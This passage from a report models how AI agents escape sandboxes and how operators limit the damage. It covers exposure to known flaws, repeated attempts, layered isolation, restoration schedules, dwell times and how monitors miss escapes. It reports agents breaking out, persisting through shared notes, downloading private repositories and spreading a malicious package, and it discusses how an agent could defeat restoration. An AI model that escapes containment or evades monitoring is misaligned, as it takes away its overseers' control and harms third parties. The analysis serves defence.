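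In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed only about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in the group's stock. The figure was less than 1 per cent for a typical 90-day period and 40 per cent over the full 14 years.

The annual figure is hard to reconcile with the average life of 6.9 years. If flaws became public at a constant rate, that average would imply about 13.5 per cent a year, more than twice the annual figure. The two figures cover different groups of exploits, because the average life leaves out flaws whose status was uncertain and flaws that disappeared when programmers rewrote the code, while the annual figure includes both in its total. It is safer to treat the old rediscovery rate as somewhere between 6 and 14 per cent a year.

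Once the group had a flaw to work with, it usually built an exploit quickly. The median time was 22 days. Almost a third of the exploits took a week or less, and one in ten took more than 90 days.

These figures describe the successes of one skilled team, and most of the exploits were probably not sandbox escapes. Even so, a buyer in 2016 could expect a newly found flaw to stay secret for years.

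### What AI discovery has changed

Rediscovery is now much more common, at least for flaws that AI tools can find. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, an email discussion among open-source developers, Lang (2026) reported that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws during the embargo, while developers prepare a fix in secret. In the same discussion, Bagnall (2026) estimated that the developers of Samba, a file-sharing program, receive more than one report for perhaps a third of its valid security flaws.

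In response, the Linux kernel's developers now tell anyone who finds a flaw with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers often report the same flaw on the same day (*Security bugs*). Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle these reports, as saying that the kernel's security list received two or three a week about two years earlier and five to ten a day in 2026. Most of the recent reports were correct.

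The one-third figure for Samba can't be compared directly with RAND's 5.7 per cent, because Bagnall counted reports to a single project and gave no time period, while RAND tracked exploits that a private group kept secret. But if outsiders rediscovered a third of a secret stock of flaws every 90 days, at a constant rate, the average life of a flaw would be about seven months instead of 6.9 years.

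Some flaws will still last much longer. Duplicate reports show which flaws today's tools find easily, but not which ones every tool misses. d'Antoine, whose firm works in the exploit trade, calls a zero-day a "half-day" if it is in software that AI models search heavily. The maker doesn't know about it yet, but a buyer should expect it not to last long. A flaw in obscure device code might still last for years, so an average lifetime across both kinds of flaw would be a poor estimate for either.

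Building exploits has become easier too. Forescout, a security company, tested 50 AI models in 2026 and found that half could produce a working exploit on their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* (2026). A year earlier, 93 per cent of the models it tested had failed. Forescout's tasks may have been much easier than the RAND group's, so these results don't show that the RAND group's 22 days have shrunk to hours.

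There is little sign so far that attackers favour the flaws AI finds. VulnCheck found that only 14 of 1,061 such flaws from the first half of 2026 had been exploited, about the same share as for all flaws. CyberScoop cautions that none of the major AI systems for finding flaws had been running for the whole six months. Attackers did become faster. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws but almost none of them*, reports that the median time from disclosure to first known use fell from 120 days to 80 among exploited flaws. About 23 per cent of exploited flaws were in use by the day of disclosure.

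For an operator, quicker rediscovery removes some zero-days and creates more known flaws, so more of the risk falls in the patch gap.

### How often a host has a known open flaw

The first estimate is the share of time that a host spends with at least one known, unpatched escape flaw. If flaws become known at a rate of *r* a year and each stays open for *g* years, then *r* × *g* are open at any time on average. If they arrive independently, the chance that at least one is open is

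1 − exp(−*r* × *g*)

Six flaws a year is close to the 2026 rate for the Linux kernel beneath virtual machines. At that rate, with a 14-day patch gap, *r* × *g* is 0.23 and the host is exposed 21 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a 2-day gap. The table varies both the flaw rate and the patch gap. Two flaws a year is the average since 2024, and 14 a year is the upper end of the range for 2026. No public count exists for a container whose settings leave many kernel flaws within reach, so the rate of 24 a year is an assumption.

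| Flaws per year | 2-day gap | 14-day gap | 25-day gap | 90-day gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 7% | 13% | 39% |
| 6 | 3% | 21% | 34% | 77% |
| 14 | 7% | 42% | 62% | 97% |
| 24 | 12% | 60% | 81% | Over 99% |

Patching quickly reduces exposure in every row. With a 2-day gap, even a host facing 14 flaws a year is exposed no more often than one facing two a year with a 14-day gap. But the gap has to be counted from when the flaw or its fix becomes public, even if the operator's Linux distribution releases its update later. For Januscape, this puts even the Ubuntu users who patched fastest in the 25-day column, unless the vulnerable feature was already off.

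A few slow fixes can greatly increase exposure even when most fixes are fast, because exposure depends on the average gap. If an operator installs nine fixes in ten in two days but takes 90 days to install the tenth, the average is 10.8 days. At six flaws a year, exposure is then 16 per cent, compared with 3 per cent if every fix took two days.

Flaws that become known together reduce the total time exposed, because their gaps overlap. If the six flaws arrived as three pairs, a 14-day gap would mean exposure 11 per cent of the time instead of 21. The three related memory flaws in KVM suggest that some grouping is realistic.

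These percentages apply to a short run at a random moment. An agent that runs for a month can also use any flaw that becomes known during that time. With six flaws a year and a 14-day gap, the chance that it encounters at least one open flaw is 52 per cent. Cutting the gap to two days lowers this only to 41 per cent, although the agent would then have to exploit the flaw within those two days. Over a full year, the agent would almost certainly encounter an open flaw.

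The estimate overstates the chance of escape through a known flaw, because not every listed flaw works against every host and the agent may fail to exploit one that does. It can also understate the total chance of escape, because it leaves out zero-days, such as Januscape before June 2026.

### Many attempts

If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

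1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 attempts, at perhaps a dollar each, is 63 per cent. The chance falls to about 10 per cent if *p* is ten times smaller, and at least one escape is almost certain if *p* is ten times larger.

But a thousand copies of an agent in identical sandboxes face the same software and settings, so their attempts aren't independent. The table shows three situations with the same 0.1 per cent chance per attempt but different reasons for it.

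| Chance that the shared set-up has a usable weakness | Success per attempt if it does | Chance of at least one escape in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 1% |

The expected number of escapes is one in all three rows, but in the last row there is a 99 per cent chance of none and a 1 per cent chance of about 100. An operator who copies one set-up across thousands of machines therefore replaces frequent small failures with a rare large one.

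Repeated attempts can also make up for a model's lack of ability. Tarreau (2026) argues that a determined person can run a small model several times to find what a larger model would find faster. If so, restricting access to the best models mainly raises the number of attempts an attacker needs. That helps against flaws a small model finds only occasionally, but not against those it finds on most tries.

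Current tests are too small to show that *p* is low enough. Escape's test of hardened containers, for example, had about 12 failed attempts. If *n* independent attempts all fail, *p* could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that *p* is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures. To keep the chance of an escape in 1,000 runs below 5 per cent, *p* must be no more than about 0.005 per cent, and showing that would take about 58,000.

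### Two layers and a shared kernel

The NCSC recommends several layers of isolation. The usual justification is that the layers' probabilities of failure multiply together. Suppose each of two layers has a known open flaw 21 per cent of the time. If the two are independent, both have one at once about 4 per cent of the time.

Nesting one container inside another doesn't give this benefit against kernel flaws, because both rely on the same host kernel and a flaw that defeats one may defeat both. The table assumes six flaws a year in each layer and varies how many the layers share.

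| Shared flaws, out of six a year | Both layers open, 14-day gap | Both layers open, 2-day gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.1% |
| One | 7% | 0.6% |
| Three | 12% | 1.7% |
| All six | 21% | 3.2% |

Shared flaws matter most when the layers are well maintained. One shared flaw a year nearly doubles the exposure with a 14-day gap, but makes it about six times as large with a 2-day gap. With the shorter gap, two separate flaws are rarely open at once, so the shared flaw causes most of the remaining risk. A careful operator therefore gains more from a layer with different code than from a second copy of the same one.

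Putting a container inside a virtual machine is much better than nesting two containers, because the virtual machine has its own kernel. But the layers can fail together even without a shared flaw, because an operator who is slow to update one is probably slow to update the other. If half of all operators have a 2-day gap on both layers and half have a 60-day gap on both, each layer is open 33 per cent of the time on average. Multiplying gives an 11 per cent chance that both are open, but the true figure is 20 per cent, almost all of it from the slow operators.

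The agent's ability has the same effect. A model good enough to escape from a container is more likely than an average model to escape from a virtual machine, so its success against the first layer should raise our estimate of its chance against the second. Some routes also bypass both layers. If an agent can reach the internet through a weak package server 1 per cent of the time, adding layers around the agent will not bring the total risk below 1 per cent.

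### Four boundaries compared

The table applies the first estimate to four kinds of sandbox. For ordinary virtual machines, it uses six flaws a year, which is about how many affected an Intel host running QEMU in 2026 if the host allowed nested virtualization. For microVMs, it uses two or three, the number of 2026 kernel flaws that could affect one. For hardened containers, the low end of the range counts only flaws in the container software, and the high end is the assumed 24.

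| Boundary | Usable flaws per year | Known flaw open, 14-day gap | Known flaw open, 2-day gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured container | Not applicable | Always open | Always open |
| Hardened container | 2 to 24 | 7% to 60% | 1% to 12% |
| Ordinary virtual machine | 6 | 21% | 3% |
| MicroVM | 2 to 3 | 7% to 11% | 1% to 2% |

A misconfigured container gives almost no protection against an agent that tries to escape. This holds for any reasonable inputs to the estimate. Even if each try had only a one in ten chance of success, ten independent tries would give the agent a 65 per cent chance of escaping at least once, at a total cost of a few dollars. Updates don't help, because the fault is in the settings. The container can still prevent accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder.

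How much protection a hardened container gives depends on its settings. It could match a microVM on this measure if they block nearly all kernel flaws, but if they block few, it is worse than a virtual machine even with fast updates. The available tests show only that good settings stop an agent with a few minutes and a $2 budget. Until somebody runs much longer tests, a hardened container is better used as an inner layer than as the only one. Adding gVisor should help, but the evidence for how much is equally limited.

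The tests suggest that bounty prices overstate the strength of an ordinary virtual machine. Google has paid $250,000 for an escape, yet the Trail of Bits agent escaped in about 12 hours. The run almost certainly cost a small fraction of the bounty. At $8 per million input tokens, $250,000 would buy about 31 billion tokens, and an agent would have to process more than 700,000 a second to read them all in 12 hours. An up-to-date virtual machine should stop cheap, brief attempts, but an operator shouldn't rely on it alone against a capable agent that has a day to work.

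A microVM has the best estimated protection of the four, and the Trail of Bits agent failed to escape from one. Its advantage over an ordinary virtual machine holds at any flaw rate if the operator patches both equally fast and the microVM exposes less code. Slow patching removes that advantage, since a microVM with a 14-day gap is exposed 7 to 11 per cent of the time, two to three times as often as an ordinary virtual machine with a 2-day gap. Both depend on the host's kernel, so the next flaw like PwnEscape could affect them on the same day.

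## Models of defence by detection and restoration

How much detection and restoration help after an escape depends on how fast the operator acts, how cheaply the agent can escape again, and how much harm it does in the meantime. Security researchers have modelled these factors since at least 1998, but they had human intruders in mind, and some of their conclusions don't hold for an AI agent.

### Protection measured in time

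The security writer Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, proposed judging a defence by comparing three times. It is adequate if

*P* > *D* + *R*

where *P* is how long the protection holds against an attacker, *D* is how long the defender takes to detect the attack, and *R* is how long the response takes. The legal technology magazine Peer to Peer (2025) gives the example of a bank whose alarm takes two minutes to alert the police, who need another five to arrive. The vault has to hold for more than seven minutes. If it holds for only four, the robbers have three minutes with the money.

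Schwartau doubts that anyone can measure *P* for a computer network, because administrators misconfigure their defences, or switch them off for maintenance and forget to switch them back on. He therefore sets *P* to zero, which makes the attacker's time inside equal to *D* + *R*. In his example, a network detects an attack in 10 seconds. Notifying somebody takes 2 minutes, that person needs 5 minutes to reach a keyboard, and the repair takes 2 minutes. The owner then has to ask how much damage an intruder could do in 9 minutes and 10 seconds.

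A misconfigured container provides almost no delay, since Sonnet 5 got out of several in under a minute. The Trail of Bits virtual machine held for about 12 hours, which would easily satisfy the rule. But that delay helps only if the alarm sounds when the attack begins, as it does when a robber starts drilling into a vault. If the operator monitors only for strange activity on the host, detection can't start until the agent is already there. The agent then has the full 9 minutes and 10 seconds, however long the sandbox held. A strong sandbox therefore gains the operator time only if a person or program is also monitoring what happens inside it.

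An alarm also has to lead to a response. When OpenAI's responders let the test continue after the June 2026 alert, *D* was about a day, but *R* had no limit. Schwartau considers response the most neglected part of security and recommends that managers agree in advance how to respond to each kind of alert. He has seen companies nearly come to a standstill during an attack because nobody had done this.

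### The FlipIt game

Schwartau's rule assumes that the defender eventually detects the attack. In *FlipIt*, van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) asked what a defender should do if it may never detect the attack. Three of the four authors worked for RSA, a security company that had recently suffered a serious intrusion.

FlipIt is a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource, such as a computer or a password. Either can move at any time to seize it, and each move has a fixed cost. The attacker might move by running an exploit, and the defender by reinstalling the machine from a clean copy. Neither can see who controls the resource until they move, so the defender may incur the cost of restoring a machine that was already clean.

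Each player's score is the share of time in control minus the cost of moving. If *k* is the cost of a move, measured in time of control, and a player moves *α* times a day, then

score = share of time in control − *k* × *α*

If each attack deducts the equivalent of 10 days' control from the attacker's score, an attacker who attacks every 50 days and controls a machine 40 per cent of the time scores 0.40 − 10/50 = 0.20. A player who expects a negative score does better by not playing.

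Suppose the defender restores the machine at a fixed interval and the attacker doesn't know when the restorations happen. An attack then arrives at a random point between two restorations, so the attacker keeps control for half an interval on average. If an attack costs *k*, it costs more than it gains whenever the interval is shorter than 2*k*. Attacking more often doesn't help, because an attacker who already holds the machine gains nothing by seizing it again.

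For example, if an escape costs $50,000 and control of the host is worth $5,000 a day to the attacker, the escape costs as much as 10 days of control, so *k* is 10 days and the limit is 20 days. If the operator restores the host every two weeks, the attacker keeps it for seven days on average and earns $35,000, which is $15,000 less than the escape cost.

### Restoring without fixing

The 20-day limit assumes that every attack costs $50,000. But most of that money pays for finding the flaw and building the exploit, which the attacker still has after the operator restores the host. If the clean copy contains the same flaw, a second escape might cost only $5 of computing. Then *k* is 0.001 days, or 86 seconds, and the operator would have to restore the host about every 3 minutes.

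The table shows the longest interval that makes attacks unprofitable when control is worth $5,000 a day. The $800 row corresponds roughly to the price of reading 100 million tokens with Anthropic's newest models. The last column is for an attacker who has learned the schedule.

| Cost of each escape | *k* | Attacker doesn't know the schedule | Attacker knows the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 50 days | 100 days | 50 days |
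| $50,000 | 10 days | 20 days | 10 days |
| $800 | 3.8 hours | 7.7 hours | 3.8 hours |
| $5 | 86 seconds | 2.9 minutes | 86 seconds |

If an operator restores the host every day but never fixes the flaw, an attacker who runs the exploit ten times a day, at random with respect to the restoration schedule, controls the host 95 per cent of the time. The attacker earns $4,750 a day, spends $50 a day on computing, and recovers the original $50,000 in about 11 days. Restoring the host without fixing the flaw therefore loses nearly all its deterrent effect.

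Using one exploit on many systems has a similar effect even before the first restoration. If the attacker uses the $50,000 exploit on 100 similar hosts, each attack costs $500, and the interval has to fall from 20 days to less than five hours.

van Dijk and colleagues distinguish between patching a machine and reinstalling it. A patch can't remove an intruder who got in through a zero-day, but reinstalling the software can. A clean copy with the old flaw, however, lets the same intruder straight back in. The operator needs to do both, and to fix the right flaw it has to know how the agent escaped. Wiping the host may destroy the evidence, so the operator should first save a copy of the host's disk and keep its logs on another machine.

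Even doing both may not be enough. OpenAI did both to its package server in early July, and its agents were back on the internet within days. A fix makes the next escape only as hard as finding another way out, which was evidently easy for those agents.

Restoration also costs money, which limits how often it makes sense. At $500 a time, restoring a host every 20 days costs $25 a day. Restoring it every 2.9 minutes would take about 500 restorations a day and cost about $250,000. Van Dijk and colleagues calculate when a defender should restore often enough to drive the attacker out altogether, assuming that the attacker knows how often the defender restores but not exactly when. Doing so is the best policy only if an attack costs at least 0.54 times as much as a restoration. If the host is worth $5,000 a day to both sides and an attack costs $5, a restoration must cost no more than about $9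 for this policy to be best.

"FlipIt: The Game of Stealthy Takeover" predicted that virtual machines would help defenders, because replacing one takes much less effort than rebuilding a physical computer. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the game to replacing virtual machines, resetting passwords and changing cryptographic keys. Replacing a microVM takes even less effort than replacing an ordinary virtual machine, since a new one starts in a fraction of a second.

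But replacing the sandbox doesn't clean the host once an agent has escaped the microVM. To undo the escape, the operator has to restore the host and anything else the agent reached from there, which takes longer and interrupts every other sandbox on the machine. Replacing sandboxes frequently is still useful against an agent that hasn't yet found its way out.

### Fixed and random schedules

A fixed schedule of restorations is easy to run, but an attacker can easily learn it. In one version of FlipIt, the attacker learns at each move when the defender last moved, as a password thief can by noticing when a stolen password stops working. If the defender follows a fixed schedule, this attacker soon knows when every future restoration will happen and strikes immediately after each one.

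The attacker then holds the host for nearly the whole interval instead of half of it, so the limit falls from 2*k* to *k*. At an interval of 20 days, the attacker earns about $100,000 from the $50,000 escape. The operator also pays for restorations that barely interrupt the attacker's control.

Suppose the operator instead picks the times at random, so that the chance of a restoration in the next hour is always the same. Knowing when the last restoration happened then doesn't help an attacker predict the next one. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that even a well-informed attacker does best by attacking at regular intervals or giving up.

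With random timing, the average interval between restorations still has to be no longer than *k*, or 10 days in the example, to deter every attack, so the limit doesn't return to 2*k*. Against an attacker who knows nothing about the timing, random timing is worse than a fixed schedule, because the gaps vary in length and an attack at a random moment is more likely to fall in a long one.

Restoring the host at random times works better than a fixed schedule when the operator can't afford to restore often enough to deter attacks. With random restorations every 20 days on average, the attacker's best plan is to attack about every 34 days. The operator then controls the host 52 per cent of the time, compared with almost none of the time on a fixed 20-day schedule, and the attacker's profit falls from $2,500 a day to about $930.

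Purely random timing wastes some effort, since two restorations sometimes come close together. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore simulated a schedule that waits a fixed time plus a random delay after each restoration. This schedule raised the defender's score by 15 to 140 per cent, depending on the costs. When an attack cost twice as much as a restoration, for example, the score rose from 0.50 to 0.72. They don't know whether another schedule would do better.

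### Copies that outvote a compromised one

FlipIt models a single resource that either the attacker or the defender holds. Another approach is to run several copies of a service, so that an attacker who seizes one can't control the answers users receive. This works as long as the uncompromised copies can outvote the compromised ones.

The service needs at least 3*f* + 1 copies to tolerate *f* compromised ones. Castro and Liskov explain why in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, using a service that stores a single value. Up to *f* copies may never answer, so the service must be able to proceed without them. But the silent copies may be uncompromised and merely slow, in which case *f* of the copies that did answer may be compromised. With four copies and *f* = 1, the service can store a new value once three copies have it, and later read it from any three. Any two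 groups of three share at least two copies, at most one of which is compromised, so every read includes at least one uncompromised copy that has the new value. With only three copies, the groups would have two members each and might share only the compromised copy.

Voting alone doesn't protect a service that runs for years, because an attacker can compromise one copy this month and another the next. *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (Castro and Liskov, 2000) added scheduled restoration. Each copy regularly restarts from clean code, checks its data against the other copies and replaces its cryptographic keys, so that an attacker who stole the old keys can't impersonate it. The restarts are staggered to keep the service running. The limit of *f* compromised copies then applies to each "window of vulnerability", the time the system takes to restore all its copies, rather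 than to the system's whole life. In tests with four copies, the window was as short as 2 to 10 minutes, with little delay for users.

The restarts happen whether or not anyone suspects a problem, which matters because a compromised copy can behave correctly until the attacker controls enough of the others. Rodrigues and Liskov call this tactic "lying in wait" in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Long-Lived Systems*. They also object that nobody watches the copies between restarts, and propose a separate system that regularly checks whether each is still running the right code. Sousa, Bessani and colleagues, in *Resilient Intrusion Tolerance through Proactive and Reactive Recovery*, combine the scheduled restarts with extra ones for any copy that the others flag as suspect.

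All of this assumes that the copies don't share a flaw. An attacker who finds a flaw common to all four can attack them all at once, and even a two-minute window would be too long. To estimate roughly how much this assumption matters, suppose an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of compromising any given copy in a ten-minute window. A service with one copy would fail about five times a year. The table shows how often an attacker would compromise at least two of four copies, which is enough to defeat the vote.

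| Share of compromises that use a flaw common to all copies | Expected time between failures |
|---|---|
| None | About 300 years |
| 1% | About 18 years |
| 10% | About 2 years |
| All | About 10 weeks |

One way to reduce the overlap is to run each copy on a different operating system. In *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2011) examined 1,887 flaws recorded over roughly 15 years in 11 operating systems, and found that some combinations of systems had few flaws in common. Across all 11, though, the systems' separate totals add up to 2,556, so each flaw affected about 1.35 systems on average. The data also cover reported flaws, not attacks, so we can't tell from them how often one exploit would have worked on several systems. Diversity is also less useful against an AI agent, because having to find a separate exploit for each system is a serious obstacle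 for a team that takes months to build one, but less so for an agent that found six unknown flaws in half a day.

Replication would do little to strengthen the sandbox itself. An agent needs to escape only once, so running it in four sandboxes would give it four chances, and no vote among the sandboxes could reverse an escape. Replication suits services around the agent whose answers can be compared, such as the store that keeps its logs or the program that approves its requests. Castro and Liskov acknowledge that replication doesn't keep data secret, since a single compromised copy can leak what it holds even if all the others work correctly.

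### Servers that clean themselves

Yih Huang and Arun Sood of George Mason University applied scheduled restoration to ordinary servers, without the voting. In their design, self-cleansing intrusion tolerance, several virtual machines take turns providing a service. Each stays online for a set "exposure time", after which the system shuts it down, replaces it with a clean copy and puts another clean machine online. Dark Reading's *New Intrusion Tolerance Technology Treats Attacks as Inevitable* reported in 2008 that the researchers' demonstration replaced a DNS server, which looks up internet addresses, every 45 seconds.

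In *SCIT Based Moving Target Defense Reduces and Shifts Attack Surface*, Nagarajan and Sood describe a test of how much replacing machines slows an intruder who is guessing passwords. Each replacement took the defender 44 seconds. If it interrupted the guessing, the intruder had to find the new machine and start again, which took another 166 seconds. An interrupted intruder therefore lost almost four times as much time as the replacement took. The test used ready-made exploits and left out the time needed to develop them. Sood had founded a company to sell the technology.

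Thomas Ptacek, a security consultant, told Dark Reading that the method only replaces one vulnerable server with another, and that "attacks take milliseconds, not days". The objection is sound if the attacker already has a working exploit, because each clean machine can be compromised as quickly as the last. Nagarajan and Sood describe a version that rotates between different programs that provide the same service, so an exploit for one may fail on the next. But even if the copies are identical, the intruder cannot keep a permanent base, and an attack that needs hours on one machine would have to start over every 45 seconds.

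Sood told Dark Reading that the method suits short transactions, such as loading a web page, but not file transfers or streaming. A coding agent that works on a project for hours is more like a long file transfer. Its operator would have to save the agent's work and load it into each new machine. If the agent has planted a file for a trusted program to act on, as in most of Pillar Security's escapes, the operator would restore that file too.

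### Agents that ignore cost

In FlipIt, a defender who resets the system often enough deters an attacker who compares costs with gains. A criminal who hijacks an agent, or a user who directs one to do harm, may make that comparison. An agent acting on its own has no money at stake, so it won't give up however often the defender resets the system.

Restoration can still limit how long such an agent is in control. Suppose the agent starts an escape immediately after each restoration, and every escape takes equally long. If the operator restores everything before the agent finishes, it never gets out; otherwise, it is in control until the next restoration. This is Schwartau's rule again, with the restoration interval replacing the time needed for detection and response, so it applies even if nobody notices the attack.

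| Time the agent needs to escape | Restored every 6 hours | Restored every 24 hours | Restored every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | Never in control | In control 50% of the time | 93% |
| 1 hour | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| 5 minutes | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The 12-hour row is based on the last Trail of Bits escape, so it describes one agent on one machine. It also assumes that the agent loses all its progress at each restoration. An agent that can save its notes elsewhere can continue where it stopped, and once it has a working exploit, it moves from the top row of the table to the bottom one. OpenAI's agents used their message board this way. To prevent this, the operator would have to erase the agent's memory and shared files along with the sandbox, but losing them every six hours would make the agent much less useful.

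The agent must not be able to tamper with restoration. Castro and Liskov trigger each restart with a hardware timer that software can't change, and keep the program that supervises the restart in read-only memory. Rodrigues and Liskov point out that an attacker who replaces the clean copy defeats the scheme. An operator that stores its clean copies on the host, or lets an administrator account on the host cancel a restoration, gives an escaped agent a way to stay on the host.

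### Harm that happens at once

In FlipIt, an attacker who holds a machine for twice as long gains twice as much. Van Dijk and colleagues note that the game models attackers who want lasting control rather than a "one-time mission". Many of the harms an agent could do require only a one-time mission. If it copies a password or a customer database, most of the damage happens in the first minutes.

Adding an immediate gain to the periodic game shows what changes. Let *C* be the cost of an escape in dollars, *V* the value of what the attacker can take at once, *v* the value of each further day in control, and *δ* the number of days between restorations. An attack by someone who doesn't know the schedule is profitable if

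*V* + *v* × *δ*/2 > *C*

If *V* is zero, the limit is 20 days, as before. If the attacker can immediately take data worth $30,000, they must earn the other $20,000 by staying in control, and the limit falls to eight days. If the data is worth $60,000, the attack is profitable however often the operator restores the host. Even in the 45-second exposure time of Sood's demonstration server, an attacker could copy about 560 megabytes over an ordinary 100-megabit connection.

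For this kind of harm, the operator has to reduce *V*, by keeping valuable data and passwords off the host, or stop the data from leaving. Detection helps only if it is fast enough to interrupt the copying. Restoration can remove the agent's programs, delete the accounts it created and repair the files it altered, which may prevent a small intrusion from becoming a large one. But it can't take back the four private code repositories that OpenAI's agents downloaded from Hugging Face. Anthropic also couldn't have restored the 15 outside systems that ran Claude's malicious package, because they belonged to other people.

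## What detection and restoration achieve in practice

In 2025, organisations typically took days or weeks to notice an intruder. In 2026, AI agents completed some attacks in minutes. An operator can now replace a sandbox in less than a second, but doing so doesn't recover data that has already left it.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median dwell time, or how long an intruder goes undetected, was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The figure comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, whose staff spent more than 500,000 hours investigating intrusions that year. Spies stayed hidden much longer, for a median of 122 days. So did North Koreans who had used false identities to get hired as remote IT workers.

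Dwell time depends heavily on who notices the intruder. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, organisations that detected an intrusion themselves took about nine days, while those told by an outsider took a median of 25. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) shows that 52 per cent of victims found the first evidence themselves, 34 per cent heard from an outside party, and 14 per cent heard from the attackers. Attackers often announce themselves because they want a ransom, but an escaped agent that is trying to finish a task has no reason to announce itself.

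Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) gives a much shorter median of three days, based on 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. Sophos is a security company, and 84 per cent of its data came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. More than two-thirds of the cases involved customers who already paid Sophos to monitor their systems. The median for those customers was two days, compared with five for everyone else.

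Both figures leave out intrusions that nobody has found and victims who never called either company. Sophos also excluded cases it couldn't clarify, and missing logs were among the most common problems it found, so intrusions that left few traces are probably underrepresented. The figures also don't measure how quickly operators notice AI agents. Sophos confirmed only one use of generative AI by an attacker in its cases that year, a deepfake video. Still, the 11 days OpenAI took to notice its agents' July escape falls between the two medians.

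### How fast intruders and agents move

An intruder can do serious damage in less than three days. CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's entry and its first move to another machine. Criminal groups averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. The average leaves out spies, who may prefer to move slowly. In one intrusion, the intruder began extracting data within four minutes of entry, according to SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026).

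The thieves in Sophos's cases were slower, typically taking data about 79 hours after the attack began and less than two hours before the victim detected the attack. Detection a few hours sooner might have prevented many of these thefts, unless the theft itself led to the detection.

AI agents leave defenders less time to detect and respond to an attack. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete*, quotes a CrowdStrike executive's estimate that agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a person at a keyboard. An agent also completed an attack on one of Amazon's decoy computers in under 13 minutes. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) cites a simulation by Unit 42, a research group at Palo Alto Networks, in which agents ran an entire ransomware attack in about 25 minutes. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network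 in 10 Hours*, reports that Unit 42 also investigated a real case in which agents helped an attacker break into a company's network in less than ten hours, work that would normally take weeks.

The most demanding published test is a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as having stronger security than the institute's earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start.

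| What the attacker did | Time | Attacker | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed an attack on a decoy computer | 12 minutes 42 seconds | AI agent | Columbus |
| Ran a simulated ransomware attack | About 25 minutes | AI agents | *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* |
| Moved to a second machine | 29 minutes on average | Criminal groups | CrowdStrike |
| Went after the server that controls user accounts | 3.4 hours (median) | Mostly people | Sophos |
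| Took over a simulated company network | 5 hours 18 minutes (fastest run) | AI agent | Thesis9 |
| Broke into a real company's network | Under 10 hours | Person using AI agents | Abdullahi |
| Stole data | About 79 hours | Mostly people | Sophos |

These times are for different tasks, and some of the targets were easy, such as a decoy built to attract attackers. A test without defenders also can't show how soon somebody would have noticed the attack. A fast agent may be easier to detect, because 1,500 commands an hour leave far more traces than a few dozen.

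A real attack in September 2026 on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer-run organisation, shows both effects. The attackers took over its ticketing system with two zero-days, and AI agents ran the rest of the attack. The intruders had full control within seconds, stole data and moved on to other services, according to *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* (Paganini, 2026).

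DIVD detected the attack in 19 minutes, far sooner than the medians above, but then took 19 hours to mount its first response and another nine to contain the attack. At CrowdStrike's estimated rate, an agent could have issued about 42,000 commands in those 28 hours. Instant detection would have saved DIVD only 19 minutes. DIVD's volunteers had to assemble in person, so a company with staff on duty at all hours should respond faster. With a response as slow as DIVD's, a sandbox would satisfy Schwartau's rule only if it held for more than 28 hours after the alarm, over twice as long as the Trail of Bits virtual machine lasted.

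CrowdStrike used to recommend detecting an intruder within one minute, investigating within ten and removing them within 60. The same executive told Columbus that this rule is "kind of dead", because attackers now move faster than that. CrowdStrike, Mandiant and Sophos all sell help with intrusions, so they benefit if customers worry about attackers' speed.

### What monitors catch, and how often they are wrong

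A monitor at a sandbox boundary looks for behaviour that is unusual for the program inside, such as unexpected system calls, connections to unfamiliar destinations, or crashes in the sandbox or on the host. Crashes alone are a weak signal, since Mythos Preview escaped from its test containers much more often than it crashed them.

Normal behavior is easier to define for a web server, which does the same few things all day, than for a coding agent, which may have good reasons to install software, start dozens of programs and contact a website it has never used before. A strict monitor will therefore often interrupt legitimate work, but loosening it may let an escape go undetected.

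Published detection rates look high. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security research, cites a method that detected 24 of 28 container exploits, or 86 per cent, by scanning containers in advance and then watching for unusual behaviour. Scanning alone found three of the 28. Because the test covered so few exploits, the true rate for similar attacks could be between about 67 and 96 per cent.

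Another method in the survey achieved an AUC of up to 99.97 per cent on container breakouts. At that score, it would rate a randomly chosen breakout as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal sample 99.97 per cent of the time. The share of breakouts it catches can differ, because that depends on how suspicious the operator decides a sample must be to raise an alarm. According to the survey, researchers have few realistic datasets to test on, so these methods may do worse on real systems.

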